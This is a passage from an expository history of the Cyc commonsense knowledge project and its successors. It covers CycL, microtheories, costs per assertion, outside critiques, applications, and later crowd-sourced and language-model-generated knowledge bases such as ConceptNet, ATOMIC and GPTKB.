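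At first they stored such facts in frames, which are records for single concepts with slots for their properties. The frame for coke, for example, had slots for its color and uses. Frames work well for statements that link two things, but less well for those that link three, such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio". They were also awkward for statements about what people believe or want, general claims such as "Every married person married someone", and statements about other statements. The team therefore moved to CycL, a language based on formal logic. The assumption that researchers already knew how to represent everything had been too optimistic, and the change meant redoing earlier work.

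CycL has a term for each concept, such as `Person`. People can build further terms from existing ones, as in `LiquidForm(nitrogen)`, without having to define liquid nitrogen separately. An assertion combines terms into one statement, which may be a single fact or a general rule. One of Lenat's everyday examples is that you usually cannot see people's hearts. In simplified CycL, this might be:

```
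Rule 1:
(implies
  (and (isa ?viewer Person)
       (isa ?owner Person)
       (heartOf ?owner ?heart))
  (not (canSee ?viewer ?heart)))
```

Words with a question mark are variables, which can stand for anything, and `isa` means "is a". The rule means that if the viewer and the owner are both people and the heart is the owner's, then the viewer cannot see the heart. If Cyc has the facts that Ana and Ben are people and that Ben has a certain heart, it can conclude that Ana cannot see that heart.

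The rule is a default, a statement taken as true unless something more specific overrides it. Suppose that Ana is a surgeon and is operating on Ben's heart. A knowledge engineer can leave rule 1 alone and add an exception:

```
(exceptWhen
  (and (isa ?operation OpenHeartSurgery)
       (patientIn ?operation ?owner)
       (surgeonIn ?operation ?viewer))
  Rule 1)
```

Once Cyc has the facts about the operation, it withdraws the conclusion that Ana cannot see Ben's heart. Those facts only block the argument that she cannot, so Cyc needs another rule, that surgeons in such operations can see the patient's heart, to conclude that she can. With the facts and the rule added, Cyc still gives the ordinary answer about everyone else.

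The exception resembles the ones in ripple-down rules, but it is not tied to the case that prompted it. Cyc can apply it to any surgeon. Because `OpenHeartSurgery` is a term with its own assertions, Cyc can also combine the exception with assertions about hospitals, anesthetics and blood. For the same reason, a mistake in one assertion can affect conclusions about subjects its author never considered.

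### Contexts that need not agree

The team at first tried to make each assertion as independent of its setting as possible and put them all in one pool. But an assertion such as "You can see people's noses" is true of healthy, sighted people in adequate light. If every assertion had to list such conditions, people would spend most of their time writing them and would still forget some. The team later divided the knowledge base into contexts called microtheories, each a set of assertions that share assumptions and must be consistent with one another.

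The assumption of adequate light then needs to be stated only once for the whole context, which can contain the assertion "You can see people's noses". Another context might assume total darkness and contain the assertion that you cannot see anything. These assertions do not conflict because each applies only within its own context. To use an assertion in another context, Cyc must add any assumption that the new context does not share as a condition, so the first assertion becomes "If there is adequate light, you can see people's noses". A context can also hold a child's ideas about physics, or a story in which vampires prowl the night.

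By 1995 Cyc had hundreds of these contexts, for settings such as weddings, camping trips and supermarkets. The team also used contexts for subjects on which philosophers have never agreed, including time and causality. For these it wrote several partial theories that together covered the common cases. Lenat compared the result to a suit of armor, which is made of small, rigid plates but can bend at the joints.

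Contexts also made it easier for dozens of people to work at once, because someone describing camping did not have to check every statement against the assertions about offices. But a person or program has to choose the right context for each question. If Cyc reasons about a power cut in a context that assumes adequate light, it can reach a wrong answer even if each step is correct.

### Arguments instead of certainty factors

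Cyc's assertions originally had numeric certainty factors, as MYCIN's rules did. Suppose one person enters "Shops are open on Mondays" with a factor of 0.9, and another enters "Shops are closed on public holidays" with 0.95, so that it wins when a holiday falls on a Monday. A third person adds that airport shops open on holidays and chooses 0.96 to override the second rule. The numbers now rank the rules instead of estimating certainty, and everyone who adds a rule has to know the numbers already there. Lenat wrote that builders of expert systems ended up encoding such rankings in the fourth and fifth decimal places, which became unmanageable with dozens of people and hundreds of thousands of rules.

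The team therefore dropped the numbers except where it had real statistics. An assertion is true by default, and a separate assertion can rank one default as less likely to hold than another. To answer a question, Cyc collects arguments on each side and compares them. On a Monday that is also a public holiday, there is one argument that a shop is open and one that it is closed. A third assertion ranks the holiday rule above the Monday rule, so Cyc concludes that the shop is closed. If the shop is in an airport, another argument and another ranking reverse the answer.

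When nobody has entered a ranking, general preferences can help. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) lists some that people use, such as preferring recent arguments to stale ones, short arguments to long ones, and an expert's arguments to a novice's.

This suits a reviewer much better than certainty factors do, because a person can read "The holiday rule beats the Monday rule" and dispute it, but can do little with 0.95. Digital had used RIME to make the priorities among XCON's rules explicit for the same reason. But rankings do not show how much stronger one argument is than another. A doctor who sees three weak signs of one disease and one fairly strong sign of another needs some idea of how much each sign counts, and statements of the form "A is less likely than B" do not provide it.

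### Expressiveness, speed and completeness

CycL can express nearly anything its builders wanted to write down, but a richer language makes reasoning slower. Lenat and Marcus saw this as the drawback of the whole approach, because an inference engine runs much too slowly on a logical language that can capture everything people can say in English. Most builders of knowledge bases therefore settle for a simpler language that cannot express beliefs, exceptions or statements about other statements.

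The slowness comes from the number of paths an engine may have to try. If 20 assertions could apply at each step, there are 20⁸, or about 26 billion, possible sequences of eight steps. Most lead nowhere, and an engine that applies the same general method to every problem has no good way to tell which ones do. In a language as rich as CycL, it may also search forever for a conclusion that does not follow.

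The team separated Cyc's knowledge from its methods of reasoning. People write each assertion once, in CycL. The program can also store it in a form suited to a particular kind of question, which a specialized module answers quickly. To infer that Wellington outlived Napoleon, a general prover might chain together several rules about lives, deaths and the order of events, while a module for dates only has to compare the years they died, 1852 and 1821. Another module might store categories as a hierarchy and find that every surgeon is a person by following two links upward.

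By about 1990 Cyc had some 20 inference modules, and it eventually had more than 1,100. The general prover remained as a fallback for questions that no module could handle, until the developers eventually switched it off. The modules made Cyc usable, but someone had to write each one in program code. The project aimed to put knowledge into readable statements, but it also built up a great deal of knowledge in code that only programmers could check, about which shortcuts work on which problems.

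Lenat wrote that the team had given up completeness in return for expressiveness and efficiency. An inference engine is complete if it can find every conclusion that follows from its knowledge base. Cyc may therefore miss an answer that follows from its assertions if none of its modules uses the line of reasoning that leads to it.

With defaults, the same gap can also produce wrong answers. Cyc concludes that Ana cannot see Ben's heart unless it finds that she is operating on him. If that fact is stored in hospital records and takes several steps to derive, an engine that stops too early will give the wrong default answer, supported by a readable argument. The 1985 plan allowed for something like this. Cyc was to start using its first answer while it kept looking for a better one, and to revise its conclusions if it found one. A person overseeing Cyc can inspect the arguments it found, but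 cannot tell from them whether it missed a counterargument.

### A million axioms

At the end of 1994, the project left MCC and became a company, Cycorp. Lenat reported the following year that people had entered about a million axioms by hand, using roughly 100,000 concepts. Cyc had inferred and stored millions more. The work had taken a person-century since 1984.

That comes to 10,000 axioms per person-year, or about 50 per working day. This is many times the usual rate for an expert system's rules, but many of Cyc's axioms are as simple as "Surgeons are doctors". At Cyc's rate, the 100 million axioms the team had aimed for in 1990 would have taken 10,000 person-years.

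Lenat called the exact number of axioms in Cyc a red herring. For example, Cyc knew about a thousand occupations, and entering a separate statement for every pair, such as "Doctors are rarely plumbers", would have added roughly half a million axioms. Cyc's developers instead entered one general assertion that two professions are likely to be independent unless one is a kind of the other. This assertion contains the same knowledge and is easier to correct. A million axioms could therefore cover common sense very well or very poorly, depending on how general they are.

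Several applications existed as prototypes. One checked databases for entries that violated common sense, such as employees hired before they were born or listed as their own emergency contacts. Another let people fill in a table from several databases without knowing how each stored its information. Lenat also described uses that were still years away, such as a word processor that would flag places where an author had promised to discuss something later and never did. He did not claim to know whether such programs needed Cyc or could manage with something simpler, and expected to learn the answer from experience.

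His main forecast was that learning would soon replace the hand work. He wrote that Cyc was approaching the point where it could support both machine learning and the understanding of ordinary language, and that he had very high hopes for the next ten years. In 1985 he and his colleagues had proposed judging how near that point was by measuring how many new pieces of common sense each additional article required. The 1995 report gave the number of axioms and the years of work, but not that rate.

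## What Cyc cost and what it achieved, 1995 to today

Lenat compared building Cyc to priming a water pump. Once people had entered enough knowledge by hand, Cyc would learn the rest by reading and talking with people. In 1995 he hoped it would reach this point within ten years. When he died in 2023, Cyc had about 30 million assertions but had not reached it.

### Forty years in figures

Cycorp published little about its progress after it left MCC. Yuxi Liu (2025), who judges the project a failure, pieced the record together from talks, papers and press reports. Most of the table comes from Liu's essay. The totals for 2002 are from Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002), and those for 2017 are from the University of Mannheim's lecture slides, *Public Knowledge Graphs* (2025).

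| Date | Assertions | Person-years | Cost | What Lenat or his team expected or claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1990 | 1 million | – | – | Cyc will be ready to learn by reading in 1995, and by about 2000 nobody will think of having a computer without it |
| End of 1994 | 1 million | 100 | – | Cyc is close to learning on its own |
| 2001–2002 | 1.5 million | 600 | $60 million | 10 million assertions in 2002, 100 million by 2007, and everything humanity knows by 2011 |
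| 2015–2016 | 15 million | – | – | The pump is 95 percent primed (2015), and Cyc is essentially done (2016) |
| 2017 | 21 million | 1,000 | $120 million | – |
| 2022–2023 | 30 million | 2,000 | $200 million | Language models could help Cyc to read |

The first two rows have the same number of assertions because the team rewrote much of Cyc around 1990 and had to enter a million assertions again in the new language.

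Estimates of how many assertions Cyc would need before it started to learn also changed. Around 1990 the team thought its million assertions made up 0.1 percent of common sense and that Cyc would need 10 to 50 percent, which implies 100 million to 500 million assertions. A magazine article in 1991 put the threshold at about 10 million. In 2015, when Cyc had 15 million assertions, Lenat called the pump 95 percent primed, which implies a threshold of about 16 million. The public figures were still totals and did not show how many new entries each additional article required.

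### Seven minutes an assertion

Dividing the final totals by 30 million assertions gives about $6.70 and about seven minutes per assertion, assuming 1,800 working hours a year. The two figures are not independent, since the dollar total is exactly $100,000 per person-year. They also overstate the effort spent on assertions, because the same staff wrote more than a thousand inference modules and worked on customers' projects. Lenat said in 2005 that maybe half of the company's funding moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go.

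Seven minutes is far too short for a carefully written rule. The team estimated that one took about 80 minutes, including the time to work out what it should say and to debug and test it. At that rate, 2,000 person-years would produce at most 2.7 million rules, so at least nine-tenths of the 30 million assertions must have taken much less time.

This seems to conflict with Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), which advertises tens of millions of rules. Lenat and Marcus also wrote that almost all of Cyc's hand-written assertions are general rules of thumb. But a general rule can be very simple. In one of their examples, a Cycorp employee reads "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" and asks how a reader can tell whose head it is. The employee writes that horses have heads, then generalizes this to animals. The employee can then add that an animal normally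 has only one head, keeps it for life and does not share it with another animal. Finding the first assertion takes some thought, but the rest might take a minute or two each.

Cycorp's largest public release also consisted mainly of simple statements. The 2012 version of OpenCyc, a free subset of Cyc, had about 2.1 million statements, most of which placed one concept under another, as in "Surgeons are doctors".

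Even a simple assertion has to go into the right context. Jordi Conesa and two colleagues studied ResearchCyc, a version for academics, and reported in 2010 that choosing a context could take a trained person several minutes. If that was typical, this step would have used up most of the seven minutes.

The average covers large differences between periods. Between the end of 1994 and 2002, 500 person-years of work added half a million assertions, at almost two hours each. Between 2002 and 2017, 400 person-years added 19.5 million, at about two minutes each. Lenat could have taken this as a sign that Cyc's existing knowledge was making it easier to add more, since that knowledge powered tools that helped people generalize an entry or notice that it contradicted an older one. Liu, who put the cost at $5 an assertion until 2010 and 70 cents after 2015, suggested more ordinary explanations: business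 rules that a customer has already written down are easier to enter than common sense, and most industries get cheaper with practice.

The totals are too rough to settle this. Going from 1,000 person-years in 2017 to 2,000 in 2022 would have taken 200 people, but Lenat and Marcus describe a team of about 50. The philosopher Jack Copeland gave the initial budget as $50 million in *A Case Study in Ontological Engineering* (1997). That would leave only $10 million of the 2002 total for Cycorp's first seven years.

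In *How much is a triple?* (2018), Heiko Paulheim compared the cost per triple of large collections of facts. A triple is a statement that links two things, such as "Austin is in Texas". He estimated that a triple costs $2 to $6 if people enter it by hand and 1 to 15 cents if a program extracts it from existing text or tables. The Mannheim figures for Cyc in 2017 come to $5.71 per assertion, near the top of his range for manual work. That is expensive if most of the assertions only classify one concept under another, but not if they express more than a triple can.

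The same slides give an early estimate that 250,000 rules and 350 person-years would be enough, or two and a half hours per rule. Cyc ended up with 120 times as many assertions for about six times the labor, so the early planners probably had more substantial rules in mind.

### Pratt's questions

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, was one of the few independent experts to question Cyc. He visited in 1994 with a prepared list of questions but hardly got to it, because Cyc had trouble with much easier ones. Hal Finney (2001) summarized Pratt's report in a mailing-list post:

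| What Cyc had | What Cyc lacked |
|---|---|
| Bread is food | Bread is not a drink |
| Lack of food causes hunger, and people can die of starvation | Hunger and starvation are related |
| The relative sizes of the planets | Their actual sizes |
| The earth has an atmosphere | The sky is blue |

The second row explains a complaint Pratt made to Stanford Magazine years later, that Cyc knew soup comes in eight-ounce quantities but not that people die without food. Cyc could infer hunger from a lack of food, and death from starvation, but it couldn't infer death from a lack of food because nobody had entered the link between the two steps.

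Pratt thought the project's premise was wrong and that researchers should improve how computers reason instead of filling them with facts. The hunger example fits Finney's reading better. He thought most of the facts in the knowledge base led to few further conclusions, so Cyc's answers depended on whether somebody had happened to enter the right one. If he was right, better reasoning would not have helped, because no valid inference leads from hunger to starvation without an assertion connecting them.

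A short session with one visitor cannot measure coverage, and by 2001 Cyc had about three times as many assertions. Finney doubted that this made Cyc qualitatively different. He also thought it a bad sign that Cycorp had apparently not invited Pratt or anyone else back to see how much Cyc had improved.

### Contests paid for by others

Cyc did much better in a Pentagon test in July 1998, when the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, was funding a program called High Performance Knowledge Bases. Each team received 300 pages of difficult material to enter into its system and then had to answer complicated questions about strategy. According to Cycorp, Cyc scored higher than the dozen or so other systems combined.

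Finney pointed out that this fit what Pratt had found. Cyc was good at combining facts once people had entered them, and Cycorp's staff had been practicing data entry for more than a decade. The test gave them the relevant material in advance, whereas common sense mostly concerns things nobody thinks to supply.

DARPA's next program, Rapid Knowledge Formation, ran from 2000 to 2004 and was meant to remove the need for knowledge engineers. Cycorp built KRAKEN, a tool that was supposed to let experts with no training in logic enter what they knew themselves, as MYCIN's builders had hoped physicians would.

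Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, funded Project Halo, which aimed to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer questions about science. In a six-month pilot, described by Noah Friedland and colleagues in 2004, teams from Cycorp, SRI International and the German company Ontoprise each encoded 70 pages of a chemistry syllabus for advanced high-school students. Their programs then had to answer previously unseen exam questions and justify the answers in readable English. All three programs did about as well as the median student.

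Allen gave Cycorp about $700,000, or $10,000 per page. At $100,000 per person-year, that would pay for about 20 working days on each page. In 1985 Lenat and his colleagues had planned on one encyclopedia paragraph a day. Chemistry is harder than most encyclopedia articles, and the programs had to solve problems as well as store facts. But by this time Cyc was supposed to be making new knowledge easier to add.

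The other two teams started with far less general knowledge, yet Cyc's million and a half assertions gave Cycorp no clear advantage. This is fair evidence that Cyc's common sense did not help much with textbook chemistry, but it is little guide to tasks such as understanding a news story, where common sense should matter more.

Cycorp also tested Cyc itself. William Jarrold's *Validation of Intelligence in Large Rule-Based Systems with Common Sense* described four kinds of test that the company was developing in 2001, including challenge tests, regression tests and checks on the integrity of the knowledge base. A company can use such tests to check whether Cyc is improving from month to month, but outsiders need the questions and the scores to judge that.

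Lenat expected Cyc to learn by reading, so its results in reading are the most relevant. In 1994 he and Guha reported that Cyc's grammar module could handle about 75 percent of the sentences in a typical issue of *USA Today*, but working out what a sentence means is harder. In 2006 Cycorp described a system that searched for facts, translated them into CycL and checked them against Cyc's knowledge. Human reviewers judged about half of the resulting sentences correct, so people still had to check every one.

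### Terrorists and heart patients

Liu found only two applications of Cyc that anyone had described in detail. The first was the Terrorism Knowledge Base, which Cycorp built for the US government between 2004 and 2008. It covered more than 2,000 terrorists, 700 groups and 6,500 attacks, in over 200,000 assertions.

An analyst could ask, for example, which terrorists were capable of learning to make which biological agents. Cyc matched the question to several fragments of CycL, and the analyst clicked on the ones that expressed what they meant. Cyc combined these into a query, ran it and returned names with the steps that led to each one. The names included Masami Tsuchiya of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

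Data entry worked in a similar way. The program filled in a form from a typed sentence, and an intelligence specialist with a little training corrected the form. Specialists could enter up to 100 assertions an hour, so 200,000 might take little more than one person-year. A project can add many assertions at this speed without adding much common sense, because "This group dates from 1990" counts as one assertion, as does the missing link between hunger and starvation.

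The second application was at the Cleveland Clinic, where researchers needed to find groups of heart patients in the records, such as everyone who had received a certain kind of replacement valve in 2008. As in the terrorism system, the researcher typed a phrase, chose among Cyc's interpretations and received the results with a justification. Lenat said in 2019 that the project had required about 120,000 new assertions, or 0.5 percent of the knowledge base, and that 95 percent of the assertions Cyc used to answer the queries were already in the knowledge base.

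This is the best published evidence that general knowledge entered for no particular purpose was useful later. But the 95 percent measures how often Cyc used old assertions, not how much work they saved. Suppose each question takes 20 assertions to answer, of which 19 are general, such as "An operation has a patient" and "An event in March 2008 is an event in 2008", and one is about heart valves. Reuse is then 95 percent, even if the same 19 serve for every question. A programmer could have written those 19 for the clinic in a few days. Only a comparison with a system built from scratch could show what Cyc had contributed, and nobody published one.

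Lenat and Marcus described another project with the clinic that seems better suited to Cyc. Researchers had records of patients' genes and diseases, and the statistical links between them were very noisy. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each link. For instance, a mutation might affect a nearby gene that makes a protein, which some ten steps later interferes with the upkeep of bone and leads to early osteoporosis. Such a chain often predicted something else, such as slightly raised vitamin D, and the researchers could test the explanation by looking for it in the records. Lenat and Marcus did not say how many of the predictions held up.

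Cycorp had other customers, including the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, the search engine Lycos and the bank Goldman Sachs. It stayed profitable and free of debt, which few expert-system companies managed for so long. According to Liu, the known commercial work was much like what IBM or Oracle would do for a customer with several incompatible databases.

Some former employees, writing on the forum Hacker News, had similar doubts. One suspected that some of Cycorp's customers would do better with software written for their own problem. Another wrote that much of what looked like common-sense reasoning in demonstrations came from algorithms that programmers had written by hand shortly before. These remarks are unverified, but they show why Cyc is hard to judge by its applications. A customer sees only the answer and usually doesn't care whether it came from common sense or a shortcut.

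### The melted statue

An early version of Cyc concluded that a bronze statue melted into slag was still a statue. Its knowledge base correctly stated that bronze remains bronze whether it is solid or liquid. Cyc applied this to the statue as well as the bronze, and nobody had thought to enter that a statue has to keep roughly its original shape. Cyc also concluded that everyone in the world was a friend of Doug Lenat, because all the people in its knowledge base were.

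Both errors are easy to correct once someone notices them. A knowledge engineer can trace the conclusion about the statue back to the assertion about bronze and add one about shape. If the new assertion covers every object that depends on its shape, it will also prevent mistakes about melted keys and crushed cups. Someone reading the knowledge base beforehand would probably have missed the gap, because every assertion was reasonable.

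Cyc could also produce scenarios that were possible but absurd. Asked how terrorists might attack the Hoover Dam, it proposed an attack by 1,000 dolphins trained by al-Qaeda and carrying explosives. According to a 2003 magazine report, it also predicted that someone might send anthrax through the mail six months before someone did. That prediction is hard to evaluate without the full list of Cyc's predictions. A program that generates enough scenarios will produce some that come true, and an intelligence agency needs to know which ones to take seriously.

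Lenat and Marcus acknowledged a related weakness in long arguments. Most of Cyc's assertions are true only by default, and Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps. If each step is right 99 percent of the time and the errors are independent, all hundred steps are right only about 37 percent of the time. A reviewer can therefore find no fault in any single step and still accept a false conclusion. Lenat and Marcus suggested using language models to check Cyc's conclusions, reasoning that one that rarely appears in human writing deserves suspicion, and such a check might have caught the error about dolphins.

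### OpenCyc opens and closes

In 2001 Lenat planned to speed up data entry by letting the public help. The following year Cycorp released OpenCyc, with about 5,000 core concepts and 60,000 assertions. Lenat hoped that thousands or even millions of people would add to Cyc over the internet. In 2005 the company released an online game, FACTory, in which players judged whether statements were true, false or senseless. Cycorp did not publish how much usable knowledge the game produced, and Cyc never reached the 100 million assertions Lenat had forecast for 2007.

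OpenCyc grew to 239,000 concepts by 2012. Between 2014 and 2016, as Cycorp turned toward commercial customers, it took most of its tutorials and manuals off the web. Liu recovered many of them from the Internet Archive. Cycorp stopped distributing OpenCyc in early 2017, saying that people were confusing the fragment with Cyc itself. ResearchCyc ended around 2019.

Some of the public material is still used outside the company. Kenneth Forbus, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, and his group built their own knowledge base, NextKB, partly from OpenCyc, and use it in research on reasoning by analogy. The group could have started again, so its choice to build on Cyc's concepts is good evidence that they are useful. But a researcher can find them useful without accepting Lenat's claim that enough of them would make a program able to learn by itself.

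### Disputed results

In 2015 Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher with little use for hand-written knowledge of any kind, called Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI". Ernest Davis thought the wording harsh, but he reported in *Evaluating CYC* (2016) that most AI researchers shared the opinion, including many who worked on knowledge representation. Davis, who specializes in commonsense reasoning and is sympathetic to Cyc's goal, wrote that anyone asked what interesting thing people had done with Cyc would be largely at a loss.

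As a remedy, he proposed that Cycorp choose any task and show Cyc excelling at it, as IBM had done with Watson, the program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Cycorp did not take up the proposal in public.

A year earlier, Davis and Gary Marcus had complained that outsiders could hardly tell what Cyc had accomplished. Several organizations had evaluated it privately and kept the results to themselves, and it was unclear how much of the knowledge base was common sense and how much was about medical records or terrorism. In 2023 Marcus nevertheless joined Lenat in presenting Cyc as a model for trustworthy AI. The two positions are compatible, because in the later paper Marcus and Lenat argued for Cyc's kind of reasoning and gave examples of it, but included no systematic evaluation.

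Lenat and Marcus's strongest case for Cyc was its ability to explain its answers. It can list every step of each argument and the source of every assertion used. A language model's account of its own answer is not guaranteed to do this. They also acknowledged that Cyc's knowledge was often not broad or deep enough, that Cyc was often too slow, and that it understood English less well than the chatbots of 2023.

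Liu used that last admission to argue against Lenat's whole theory. Lenat had long held that a program needs common sense to translate between human languages, and that it cannot get common sense from text alone. Turning CycL into stilted English is easy and takes hardly any common sense, so turning English into CycL must take about as much as translating between two human languages. Yet in 2023 Lenat hoped that language models, which had learned from text, would turn English into CycL for Cyc. If they can, they have learned much of the common sense that he thought text alone could not provide.

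Lenat had a possible reply. He and Marcus proposed that a language model write only a rough draft, which Cyc would repair. When they asked GPT-3 to translate into CycL a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, its version had the date touching the object. Cyc could reject this because dates do not touch things. The reply was stronger in 2023 than it is now, since it depends on language models continuing to make such mistakes. It also gives up the original plan, in which Cyc's own knowledge would be enough for it to start reading.

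Stephen Wolfram, in *Logic, Math and AI*, called Cyc "a magnificent experiment", although he never managed to use it. One clear result is that Cyc missed every date by which Lenat said it would learn mainly on its own, even with far more assertions than the 10 million once thought sufficient.

Cycorp kept the full knowledge base and most of its test results private, so outsiders can't tell what share of everyday knowledge Cyc covers, how often its answers are right, or whether customers' projects succeeded because of its common sense. The lack of published successes counts somewhat against Cyc, since the company had good reason to advertise a clear win. But it is weaker evidence than a failed test, because many of the customers were banks and intelligence agencies that don't discuss their software. A public benchmark could have settled much of this easily. For years Lenat recommended one,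 a set of sentences in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, but Cycorp published no score for Cyc on it.

According to Liu, commercial work had paid for all of Cycorp's operations since 2016, and the company continued to sell Cyc as an alternative to machine learning after the death of its founder, Lenat. In April 2026 its website still carried a description of the platform dated 2021. Liu had written to the company to ask how large the knowledge base was, who was in charge and whether anyone had tried Cyc on the public tests used for language models, but nobody replied.

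## Commonsense knowledge from volunteers, text and language models, 1999 to today

Marvin Minsky, Push Singh, Catherine Havasi and others started Open Mind Common Sense at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1999 to collect common sense from the public. It opened on the internet a year later, about two years before Cycorp released OpenCyc in 2002. Visitors wrote plain English sentences such as "A coat is used for keeping warm", without having to learn logic or choose a context. By the time the project ended in 2016, it had more than a million English sentences from over 15,000 people, whereas Cyc's first million entries had taken a person-century of paid work.

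The volunteers worked for free, but someone still had to turn their sentences into a form that a program could use. At first people could type anything. Later the website gave them templates with blanks to fill in, which were easier for a program to interpret. The result was ConceptNet, a network in which labeled relations link pairs of concepts. The sentence about coats becomes the triple (coat, used for, keeping warm). A program called AnalogySpace predicted missing links from similar concepts. If coats and scarves shared many links, but only coats had a link to keeping warm, it might predict that scarves keep people warm too.

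Triples are easy to collect because they leave so much out. For instance, the triple "person, cannot see, heart" lacks the exception for surgeons and the distinction in Cyc's rule between the viewer and the heart's owner. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) considered ConceptNet's triples too awkward and inexpressive for general-purpose knowledge.

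### Paid crowds and pattern matching

ATOMIC, first published in 2019, used paid crowd workers instead of volunteers. Its entries describe everyday events and related facts, such as what a person needed beforehand or how they feel afterwards. One entry is that X may fail to attack Y because someone is restraining X.

In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (2021), West, Bhagavatula and colleagues examined the seven of ATOMIC's 23 relations that deal with causes. Crowd workers had written about 609,000 entries for these relations at an estimated cost of $40,000, or between six and seven cents each, compared with several dollars for each of Cyc's assertions. Three raters judged each entry in a sample of 1,000. They accepted 86.8 percent, rejected 11.3 percent and could not judge the rest. The raters agreed only moderately with one another, so some of the rejections may be matters of taste.

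Programs can also search existing text for knowledge. CausalBank, a collection from 2020, has 314 million pairs of causes and effects that a program found by matching patterns. This method works best for things people write down, and Lenat's team had found that writers leave out most commonsense knowledge. West and colleagues noted that earlier automatic collections of common sense were considerably less accurate than hand-written ones. Training a network to predict existing text turned out to be a much better way of using it.

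### The police and the demonstrators

Lenat had argued in 1995 that text alone would never be enough. One of his examples was "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence." Here "they" means the police, but it would mean the demonstrators if "feared" were changed to "advocated". Lenat wrote that statistics about words could not resolve such ambiguities, but a program that already had a few facts about police and demonstrators could easily resolve them.

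Lenat's example closely resembles one that the computer scientist Terry Winograd used in the early 1970s. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd schema challenge, a test made up of such pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair differ by a word or phrase that reverses the answer, so a program can't succeed just by counting which words tend to occur together. In Lenat's pair, for example, "violence" is near both "police" and "demonstrators" in both sentences.

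A language model estimates how probable a piece of text is. To use one on the test, a researcher can replace the pronoun with each candidate and compare the results:

1. The police arrested the demonstrators because the police feared violence.
2. The police arrested the demonstrators because the demonstrators feared violence.

If the model gives the first sentence a higher probability, its answer is the police. To get the other half of the pair right, it must give the sentence naming the demonstrators a higher probability when the verb is "advocated". Nobody enters a statement about what police want. Training adjusts the network's weights until it predicts text well, and predicting text well evidently requires something that serves the same purpose as such a statement.

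Trained language models did so well that a 2023 history of the test is titled *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who helped write it, both sympathized with Cyc's aims and had no reason to exaggerate what language models could do.

Chaudhri and colleagues treated the result as a weakness of the test, because programs passed it without the explicit common sense it was supposed to detect. They were right to be cautious about the scores, since a model can be trained on similar sentences and learn little else. But Lenat was wrong that statistics could not resolve these sentences. His claim held only for the simple word counts of his day. Cyc does still have the advantage that a reviewer can look up its assertions, whereas the language model's output shows only that it scored one sentence above another.

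### GPT-3 as an author of common sense

If a language model has learned common sense from text, it may be able to write some of it down. West and colleagues tested this with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. They showed it samples from a set of 100 good examples of events written by crowd workers, and it produced 165,000 new events, such as "X steals his grandfather's sword". A smaller version of GPT-3 then wrote ten completions for each pairing of an event with one of the seven relations. For the theft of the sword, one completion was that X is punished by his grandfather.

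Raters accepted a smaller share of these entries than of the crowd's. West and colleagues therefore collected human judgments of 10,000 entries and trained a second network, the critic, to predict which entries people would reject. The critic learned to discard entries such as "X cannot find his shirt, so X is wearing a shirt".

| Source | Entries | Accepted by raters |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.6 million | 86.8% |
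| GPT-3, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% |
| GPT-3, lightly filtered | 5.1 million | 88.4% |
| GPT-3, strictly filtered | 2.5 million | 96.4% |

Generating the entries cost about $6,000. The raters earned 17 cents per task, so the 10,000 judgments would have added at most $1,700. An acceptable entry in the strictly filtered collection therefore cost about a third of a cent, compared with about seven and a half cents for one from the crowd. A much smaller model trained on the filtered entries also did better than GPT-3. Raters accepted 87.5 percent of the smaller model's answers about new events and 73.3 percent of GPT-3's.

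The results are impressive, but the machine-written entries were more repetitive than the crowd's. For the relation that describes how X feels, GPT-3 wrote over a million entries with only about 2,000 different answers, while the crowd's 62,000 entries had about 12,000. Bland answers are hard for raters to reject, so blandness helps raise the acceptance rate. West and colleagues also left physical and temporal common sense for later work, including the kind of knowledge Cyc had lacked about its melted statue.

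People were still needed, but they now judged statements instead of writing them, much as pathologists corrected a program's reports under ripple-down rules. Judging is faster, but a rater who sees one entry at a time cannot notice what is missing from the collection.

### A hundred million facts for $3,500

Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, tried to collect every claim about the world that a model would produce. They prompted GPT-4o mini for facts, in the form of triples, about Vannevar Bush, an engineer who had imagined a web of linked documents in 1945. A program picked out the names in the answers, prompted the model about each one, and repeated the process with the new answers. It reached MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three. After 27 hours it had collected 101 million triples, which they called GPTKB.

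Two later versions used stronger models. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the process with GPT-4.1. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes version 2.0, which used GPT-5.1 to state the facts and a smaller model to work out which names referred to the same thing.

| Version | Model | Triples | Cost of running the models | True | False |
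|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4o mini | 101 million | $3,500 | 31% | 7% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | $14,136 | 75.5% | 19.5% |
| 2026 | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | $6,992 | 94.5% | 2% |

The remaining triples were mostly plausible statements that the judges could not confirm, which made up 61 percent of the first version. The accuracy figures are not strictly comparable because the checking methods differed. For the first two versions, another language model compared 1,000 triples with search results. The 2026 figures come from human checks of only 200 triples, so the 94.5 percent could easily be off by three points, though an automatic check of 1,000 triples from that version gave a similar 92.8 percent. Even allowing for these differences, accuracy improved greatly in two years.

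A true triple in the latest version cost about a fiftieth of a cent, tens of thousands of times less than an assertion in Cyc. That figure excludes the cost of training the model, and the knowledge is of a different kind. The most common entries in the 2025 version are people, films, companies and books, the sort of things an encyclopedia covers. The GPT-3 experiment comes closer to what Cyc's staff worked on, the commonsense knowledge that an encyclopedia assumes its readers already have.

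### Spouses, rivers and the euro

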